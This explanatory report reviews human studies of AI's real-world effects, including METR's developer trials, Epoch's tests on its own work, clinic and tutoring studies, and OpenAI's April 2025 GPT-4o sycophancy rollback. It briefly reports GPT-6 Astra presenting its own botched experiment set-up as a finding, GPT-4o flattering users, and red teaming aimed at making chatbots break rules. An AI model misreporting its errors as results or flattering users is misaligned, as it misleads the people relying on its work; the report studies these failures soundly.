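The 19% slowdown was measured among experts working on mature code they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A later reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated what repeat trials might find if their true effects varied as much as those in medical and economic trials. The results could range from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI did not improve. This range depends heavily on an assumption borrowed from other fields, so it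 is a poor forecast for any particular team, but it is a reason not to treat a trial of 16 people as an estimate for programmers in general. The reanalysis gives a 66% to 79% probability that the average effect is a slowdown.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they did not trust the results.

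| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither group's result establishes a saving by itself. Among the original developers, the estimate fell from +19% to −18%. If the two estimates were independent, that drop would be about 2.3 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, more than chance would usually produce. But six of the 16 did not return, and they may have differed from the ten who did.

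The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The design required them to do so on about half their tasks, so a growing share refused to take part. The study therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of almost half. If the developer withheld the tenth task, the study would record no saving.

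METR (2026) therefore considers the estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. However, the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, whom METR would most like to study.

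Time records had also become less reliable. In early 2025, developers mostly worked alongside the AI on one task. By the end of the year, many were giving a task to an agent, a system that can edit files and run programs by itself, and working on something else while it ran. If a developer starts an agent, spends an hour on another task and then checks the agent's work for ten minutes, the first task could count as ten minutes or as seventy. METR considered this less serious than the missing tasks, but there is no clear rule for dividing the hour between the two tasks.

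Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one completed none of them. Others said that the quality, testing and documentation of their finished code differed depending on whether they had used AI. If the standards differ, a developer is not doing quite the same job with AI as without it, even if they described the job before the coin flip.

METR's design needed people to be willing to give up the AI tool for half their tasks, and they became less willing as they came to rely on it. The same could happen in any trial that takes away something people use every day. Benchmarks avoid this problem because running a model on a set of tasks doesn't require anyone to give up a tool.

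### What METR has done since

METR considered several ways forward, each with drawbacks. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the incentive to hide particular tasks, but would put off people who do not want to work entirely without AI. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also planned to use surveys, records of real work and experiments with fixed tasks.

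As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published another trial that randomises developers' own tasks. In May 2026 it published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the effect is that large. Its first trial is a good reason for doubt, since the developers in it believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down by almost as much.

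Another METR note from May distinguishes between AI's effects on the tasks people used to do, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work. These effects can differ greatly. A developer might use AI to build a chart of website visits in an hour instead of two days, but without AI she may never have built it because it wasn't worth two days of her time. An experiment that records only her current tasks would exaggerate the value AI has added to her work.

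The latest result comes from a pilot with a fixed task, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a script that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

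Everyone in METR's pilot had an AI model, so nobody had to agree to work without one. Everyone also had the same task, so nobody could withhold the tasks on which AI would help most. But the pilot lacked the realism of METR's earlier trials because participants had not chosen the task, and it did not measure how they would have done without AI. The speed-up from one model to the next is still useful for tracking progress, but it would be the same whether the older model had helped people a great deal or not at all.

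METR has also tried to measure the effect of AI on a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers examined internal data, much of which Anthropic did not allow them to publish. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

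This assessment covers things that a trial of two-hour coding tasks leaves out, such as research decisions and the combined effect of many people using AI. But it had no comparison group, so the researchers had to infer what would have happened without AI. They also measured progress with benchmarks, which limits what the assessment can show about less well-defined work.

### When faster work makes more work for others

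METR's trials recorded the developers' time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested, but not the reviewer's time. If AI lets a developer write code faster but that code takes longer to review, the developer will appear more productive even if the team gains little.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, such as code changes, entries in project-tracking software and calendar appointments. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at other firms over the same period. Both coding assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

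The dataset is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one team. But firms chose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may also have been changing in other ways. Nor can we tell from the records whether reviewers asked for more revisions because the code was worse or because they had become more suspicious of it.

### Epoch AI's own work, with no user

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested models on work its staff regularly do. The first round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported the results in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. For each task, Epoch listed requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet, and a model's score was the share it met.

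The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean they did 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader who didn't check the set-up could have believed.

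Fable 5.1 had trouble with Epoch's visual style. Despite having many examples, it produced a graph crowded with information, while an Epoch designer made a simple chart from the same assignment. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. However, they removed one easier task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate that step.

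*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the next round, published on 17 November 2026, tested these two newer models and four others. The two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so an employer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either. But when people graded the models' work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

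None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so replacing the human graders with an LLM judge would have been risky.

Like a benchmark, Epoch's test scores the AI without a user, but its real tasks and expert graders make it much more realistic. In an office, an employee might have noticed the short text limit, asked the model to run the experiment again, and ended up with a good result and several hours saved. The employee might also have missed the mistake and published it. The scores don't measure which would happen more often. A 17-point lead without users could also grow once people start correcting the models, or shrink, as the gap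 between GPT-4o and Llama did in ChatBench.

The results also reflect the preferences of one small research organisation. A company with different standards might rate the same graph higher, and a ranking based on a handful of tasks could change if Epoch replaced two or three of them.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Bad decisions are harder to revise in a clinic than in a software project, so a system that warns staff during the visit could be especially valuable. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied such a system, called AI Consult, at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI worked with Penda on the study.

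AI Consult reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and responds with a colour. Green means it found no problem, yellow means it has advice the clinician may want to read, and red means it found a possible danger the clinician should look at before going on. The clinician still makes every decision.

The researchers compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult, and independent physicians rated the records of a sample. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect in this figure.

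A medical exam could have tested whether GPT-4o recognises a dangerous prescription, but not whether a busy clinician would read the warning and change the prescription. At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda responded with peer coaching, feedback on how each clinician used the tool, and incentives. Korom and colleagues consider this effort necessary for the results, so a clinic that installed the same software without similar support might see much less benefit.

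The physicians who looked for errors worked from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may only reflect better notes. The study covers one chain of clinics, with its own electronic records and managers keen to make the tool work. It provides little evidence about hospital specialists, or about patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home, with no clinician to catch its mistakes.

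### NIST's field tests

The studies so far each used their own measures, which makes it hard to compare systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to create a common procedure with its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, announced in 2024. ARIA tests each application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would, and NIST examines the conversations and how the testers perceived them.

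The pilot used three low-stakes scenarios, each standing in for a more serious problem. One application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, another had to suggest meals suited to different people's needs, and the third had to give accurate travel information. An application that reveals how a series ends, for instance, might also reveal confidential information.

A benchmark could test whether the model refuses to reveal a story's ending when asked directly. In field testing, a person may learn the ending without trying to, for example by asking whether it is worth getting attached to a character. Comparing field tests with red teaming also helps separate failures that ordinary users are likely to meet from those that take deliberate effort to provoke.

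ARIA is more controlled than the METR trials and less situated. NIST chose the scenarios, and testers risk little more than learning how a television series ends, whereas an employee who leaks a client's records could lose their job. People may be more careful when more is at stake, or more determined to get an answer, so a good result on television plots is weak evidence that an application will protect medical or commercial secrets.

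### Aristidou's fieldwork in hospitals

Angela Aristidou, a professor at University College London, spends time inside organisations to study how they work with AI. *AI benchmarks are broken* (2026), Aristidou's essay for *MIT Technology Review*, describes hospital radiology departments in California and near London that used AI systems with excellent test results. The systems could read scans quickly and accurately, but staff needed extra time to reconcile the output with hospital reporting standards and national regulations, so a tool that looked faster in testing caused delays in practice.

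A benchmark of scans would have missed this because it ends with the model's reading. In a hospital, a radiologist has to turn that reading into a report that other doctors can use, and treatment decisions often involve several specialists who weigh the scan against the patient's history and wishes. Aristidou therefore argues that evaluators should study teams as well as individuals, and ask whether AI improves the team's discussion and how easily its members can notice and correct the system's errors. These studies should also run for longer, since a team's habits take time to change.

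Fieldwork like this is good for finding problems that nobody thought to measure. METR's researchers planned from the start to record time, whereas an observer in a hospital may discover that a reporting form is causing the problem. But Aristidou's account does not establish how common the delays are, or how long the same staff would have taken without AI. A hospital with different forms, or one that had redesigned them before installing the system, might not have the problem.

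## Following users over time: longitudinal trials and records of real use

Individuals, like hospital teams, need time to change their habits around a new system. Someone using a chatbot for the first time may like it partly because it is new, and rate it higher than they would a month later. A single session also can't show the skill or carelessness that people develop with practice. Over longer periods, a person may grow attached to the chatbot or lose the ability to do the task without it.

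When people who use AI lose skill, the loss is easy to overlook because it shows only when they work without the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts the best-known example, a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. A test of the AI's accuracy could not have detected this fall. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain some of it.

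### Measuring the same people repeatedly

In a repeated-measures design, researchers measure people before they start using a system and again at set intervals. In the randomised version, they also assign people to different systems and compare the groups' later scores, adjusting for each person's first score. This adjustment makes the comparison much more precise, because people usually differ from each other far more than they change in a month. If first and last scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score leaves 1 − r² of the variance in the last. With r = 0.9, which is plausible for loneliness over four weeks, 19% of the variance remains, so the trial needs only about a fifth as many participants as it would without the adjustment.

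Dropout can undo this advantage, especially if one group loses more people than the other. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials in which pupils revised for GCSE science, an exam taken at about 16, either with a tutoring platform called Medly or in their usual way. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group 27.7%. Among those who stayed, Medly pupils scored 2.56 marks (0.33 standard deviations) higher. If the control group's extra dropouts, about 26 pupils, had stayed and scored one standard deviation above average, the gap would shrink to about 2 marks. The unequal dropout alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

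People may also do better on a second test simply because they have seen the first. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this when comparing AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The researchers wrote two versions of the test, varied which came first, and gave both to a control group that watched unrelated videos in between. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group. The researchers added new AI tutors as they became available, so the study kept up with releases unusually well. But students took the second test right after one hour of tutoring, so the study did not measure how much they remembered a week later.

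A control group also guards against regression to the mean. People who happen to be unusually lonely in the first week tend to be less lonely in the fourth, whatever they do in between.

The system may change during the study. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year. If the updates had been evenly spaced, a four-week study of ordinary ChatGPT would have had about a 40% chance of including one. Researchers can avoid this by using a model snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version, but the public may be using another version by the time the study ends.

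### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest longitudinal trials of a chatbot. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked people in the United States to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Participants filled in weekly questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

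The table shows the differences at the end of the four weeks, adjusted for each person's first score. The differences in the first three columns are also adjusted for daily use.

| Outcome | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | Personal against open topics | Heavier daily use (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
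| Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. Participants' loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 is about 0.05 standard deviations. The largest effect, the engaging voice's 0.11-point reduction in dependence, is about 0.15 standard deviations.

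Holding daily use constant probably makes the voice versions look better than they are. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, so the voice itself seems to have made them talk for longer. If longer use increases dependence, comparing people at equal use leaves out part of the harm the voice does. Among heavy users, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared, and those with the neutral voice socialised less than those with text.

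The link between heavy use and loneliness is harder to interpret because participants were not assigned to use the chatbot heavily. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Since everyone had a chatbot, the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the season.

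Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final analysis. The researchers removed anyone who missed the daily task three days running or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. People who found the conversations tedious had good reason to leave, so the results come from people who were willing to talk to a chatbot every day for $100.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) kept many more of their participants in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for finishing each week, and could miss one session a week.

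The trial tested how much a chatbot should behave like a friend. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. They varied the strength of the push to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed feelings and talked about itself. A written instruction could have had a similar effect, but users can override an instruction with their own requests. In tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model's behaviour. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so they had to use an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones.

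After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell slightly and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two throughout. A test that stopped after one session would have greatly overstated how much more people enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot over time. Preference votes and much of the feedback that companies use in training come from single sessions.

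People grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Each week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average. It rose more steeply among people who talked to relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings were 6 points higher over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. They were also about to lose a small daily income, which might explain some of the general rise but not the difference between versions. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher.

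In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions about a month later. Talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot once had no significant effect on their interest in AI companions. This is good evidence that repeated use matters, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks made no measurable difference to emotional health compared with using an unfriendly one. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial ruled out all but very small effects. It could not show whether either kind of chatbot was better than having none.

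Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. That figure is probably inflated, because ratings vary from week to week and some people would fit the pattern by chance. The difference between versions of the chatbot is more informative. The researchers estimated that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

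### Better homework, no better exams

To find out whether students learn from an AI tool, researchers have to take it away before testing them. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, a study of a mathematics course on writing proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. They randomly assigned 153 students to get access to two AI tools after either the first or the second midterm exam. Everyone got the tools eventually, so no control group had to go without them for the whole course.

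One tool was a chatbot that students could ask anything. It was instructed to give hints instead of answers, but students could keep asking for more. The other tool commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the other group's. The groups did not differ significantly on the next exam, which students took without AI.

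Someone who saw only the homework would have concluded that the tools improved students' mathematics. The exam result doesn't rule out a small gain in learning, which could go undetected in a course of this size. Course rules also let students use outside help with homework, so some in the later group may have used ChatGPT, in which case the trial partly compared one AI tool with another.

Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. Use of the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores. Chen, Judicke and colleagues therefore advise against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. This advice goes further than their randomisation supports, because students chose which tool to use and how much. They adjusted for earlier marks and confidence, but a student who fell behind after the second exam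 would probably have asked for more help and also done worse on the third.

Both tools used fixed models, so the chatbot did not change during the course. Its snapshot was from August 2024, more than two years before the paper appeared. The researchers stopped collecting data before the final exam for budget reasons.

A much longer study supports the same conclusion. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. According to The Decoder, the full harm took about two years to appear. The students chose when to start using AI and reported the date from memory. The researchers compared changes in their scores with those of students not yet using AI, which is convincing only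 if the two groups would otherwise have progressed alike. That assumption would fail if students turned to AI because the course was getting too hard.

Shorter randomised experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms later unaided work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had practised fraction problems with AI went on to solve 71% of problems without it, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and kept the advantage a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no harm when people answered follow-up questions about a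 work task without AI, though it measured only short-run performance. One possible reason is that AI can explain new material but can also do the practice that a learner needs to build a skill. All three experiments were too short to test whether years of use have the effect that Strömberg and colleagues estimated.

### Logs, A/B tests and reports from users

A company that runs a chatbot can follow millions of people for years without recruiting or paying any of them. Its conversation logs record what people type and what the model replies. The company can also run A/B tests, in which it randomly gives some users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. The company or outside researchers can also ask users how particular conversations went.

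| Evidence | What it records as people use the system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Messages, replies and their timing | Why the person asked, whether they used the answer, what happened next |
| A/B tests | Ratings, choices and usage under each version | Problems users don't notice, effects that appear after the test |
| User reports | The user's purpose and their judgement of the result | Conversations nobody reports, errors the user missed |

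An A/B test is a true experiment, with random assignment, real users and tasks they chose themselves, and a company can repeat it for every release. Few other methods do so well on both continuity and realism. The weakness is usually the outcome measure. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, and a user who sends many messages may be absorbed or may still be trying to get a usable reply.

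Better outcome measures are possible, but they take longer to collect than most companies would wait when deciding on a change to a chatbot's tone. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a platform for teaching Python programming at ten Taipei high schools. The versions differed only in how they chose the next practice problem, and students took an in-person exam without devices after about five months.

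### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-documented case, favourable A/B test results misled OpenAI into releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it withdrew days later. The new version flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that score well on such signals, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

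Before release, OpenAI ran benchmarks, which it calls offline evaluations, on the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including on behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

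Experts at the company also spent time talking to the model, which staff called "vibe checks". Its behaviour felt slightly off to some of them, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

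The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B test was also a poor check on whether training had gone wrong. Thumbs-up ratings were among the results OpenAI compared in such tests, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but wouldn't have fixed this problem.

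A longer test might have helped. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this diagnosis. Steering their model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic on a benchmark, and people's initial enthusiasm for the relationship-seeking versions faded within a month. But people also became more attached to those versions, so a longer A/B test that measured only how often users came back might still have favoured the flattering version.

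OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, invite some users to try models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

The case supports giving testers more influence but does not show how much. OpenAI does not say how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. Letting any tester stop a release would have prevented this mistake but might also have blocked many harmless improvements. A specific sycophancy test is easier to justify because a company can run it on every version and compare the results.

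### MonitrLLM: users report on their own conversations

A thumbs-up would be more informative if the company also knew what the person was trying to do. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects this information. After a ChatGPT conversation, the user describes it, states its purpose, explains how it went, rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and links to the full text. The software is free, and any group can adapt the questions.

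In a two-week pilot, 26 students at an American university submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. Average satisfaction was high, at 4.19 out of 5, but in 23.1% of the conversations the student's comments or score indicated that they had not achieved their goal. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 and called it helpful, but added that it "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", a problem that neither the score nor the text of the conversation would have revealed.

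Conversations in which the student sent at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of those with a single exchange. A company that treated longer conversations as a sign of success would sometimes count failures as successes. Students are more likely to write again when the first answer is bad, and difficult tasks such as debugging need more messages anyway, so the follow-ups probably did not cause the failures.

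Ojewale and colleagues asked for conversations that students considered worth reflecting on, so the 23.1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general. The count also misses errors the students did not notice. Although the aim is to let communities evaluate AI by their own standards, the researchers wrote the questions and the categories of failure for this pilot. They suggest that future groups help design the form and that the software also collect a random sample of conversations.

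The method is cheap, and the students' only reward was a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards. A group could keep the method running through many model releases to watch for new kinds of failure. Comparing failure rates across releases would be less reliable, because people may start using a better model for harder tasks and report just as many failures.

### EUDAIMONIA: a benchmark from logged conversations

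Researchers can also turn logs into a test for new models. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to test whether models encourage unhealthy intimacy or dependence. They wrote rules with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. For example, a model should not claim to have a body or feelings, or offer itself as a replacement for human company.

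To find messages that might lead a model to break these rules, they searched 1.4 million English prompts with three AI models in turn, from the cheapest to the best. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 322 real messages. They added 647 that AI models had rewritten from other WildChat messages to make a violation more likely. An AI judge then checked 26 models' replies against the rules that each message might lead them to break, making 3,147 checks per model.

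Over 19 months, xAI's Grok models went from the worst result to the best, with violations falling from 67.3% of checks for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks but broke more of the rules. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the lowest violation rates on 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept private. This makes it unlikely that their progress came from training on the public messages, which xAI could have used because the researchers released them in May 2026, before Grok-4.7 came out.

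The logs contained wording and topics that researchers might not have invented, and reusing them makes it easy to test each new release. But the researchers selected messages likely to cause failures, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the violation rates overstate how often people encounter this behaviour in ordinary use.

The rewritten messages may also differ from real ones. Seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs that each contained a real message and a rewrite from the benchmark, and they succeeded only 29% of the time. Huang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that people could not tell them apart. But guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so people may have noticed a difference but misread it, perhaps because the rewrites matched their idea of a typical message.

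Logged conversations can show how a new model responds at a chosen point, but not how a whole conversation with it would have gone. In a log, the user's second message responds to what ChatGPT said at the time. A new model would have given a different first answer, and the user might then have written something else or stopped. Logs also don't record whether the user felt better, called a friend or came back every night for a year. The benchmark leaves out rules about long-term use, such as support for time limits, because nobody can judge them from a single reply.

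### Who can see the data

Companies hold the most complete records and decide who may see them. Fang and colleagues could study ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI supplied the accounts and four of its staff were co-authors. OpenAI removed personal information from the conversations before giving them to MIT. The company is also working with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative on tools to track learning over time, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time*. Such partnerships give researchers data they could not otherwise get, but a company can choose its partners and the questions it will support.

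There is good reason to restrict access to records of real use, because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships, and deleting names does not always make a conversation anonymous. But the restrictions also prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims about its own product. METR found this at Anthropic, where it could examine internal data but not publish much of it.

Independent researchers have found several ways around this. Chen, Judicke and colleagues built their own tools on top of OpenAI's models, so they could log every message, but they learned nothing about students' use of other chatbots. Kirk and colleagues had complete control of the open-weight model they ran, but had to recruit and pay everyone who used it. Ojewale and colleagues relied on users to donate conversations. Anyone can use public collections such as WildChat, but these contain no record of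 what users wanted or how things turned out. None of these methods would have let an outsider examine the A/B test of the April 2025 update, and OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't give the number of users in the test or their ratings.

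## Why human studies fall behind model releases

Independent researchers who can't see a company's logs have to recruit their own participants. By the time they publish, the company has usually replaced the model those participants used. This matters more if the researchers measured a success rate, which describes one model at one time, than if they measured users' habits, which may last through several models.

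### A trial beside two years of releases

Before a randomised trial can start, researchers write a protocol that sets out the question, the outcome and the number of participants, and an ethics committee reviews it. They then recruit people, collect and analyse the data, write the paper and wait for peer review. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, put the time from design to publication at one to two years.

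The table compares a hypothetical trial with OpenAI's main GPT releases. The trial's four months of preparation are an assumption, but its later stages last about as long as those in the Oxford trial of health advice.

| Stage of the trial | Dates | Main GPT releases |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, ethics review, start of recruitment | January to April 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), GPT-4.1 (April) |
| Data collection | May to July 2025 | None |
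| Analysis and writing | August 2025 to February 2026 | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) |
| Peer review and publication | March to November 2026 | GPT-5.4 (by March), GPT-5.5 (by June), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 (September), GPT-6.2 (November) |

The months for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from *The 2026 Intelligence Index*, an anonymous online price list. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the table gives the month by which other researchers were already testing them.

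Suppose the researchers named GPT-4o in their January protocol. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, so it would have been 30 months old when the paper appeared. If they had instead picked GPT-4.1 just before the first participant started, the model would have been 19 months old and eight releases behind. No better choice of GPT model was available in April 2025, so the 19-month delay comes from the speed of the study. Posting the paper online at submission, at the end of February 2026, would have cut the delay to about ten months and three releases.

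The trial's timing was also lucky, because no main GPT release came out during its three months of data collection. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI released a new version about every two months, so a trial of the same length then would almost certainly have overlapped with a release.

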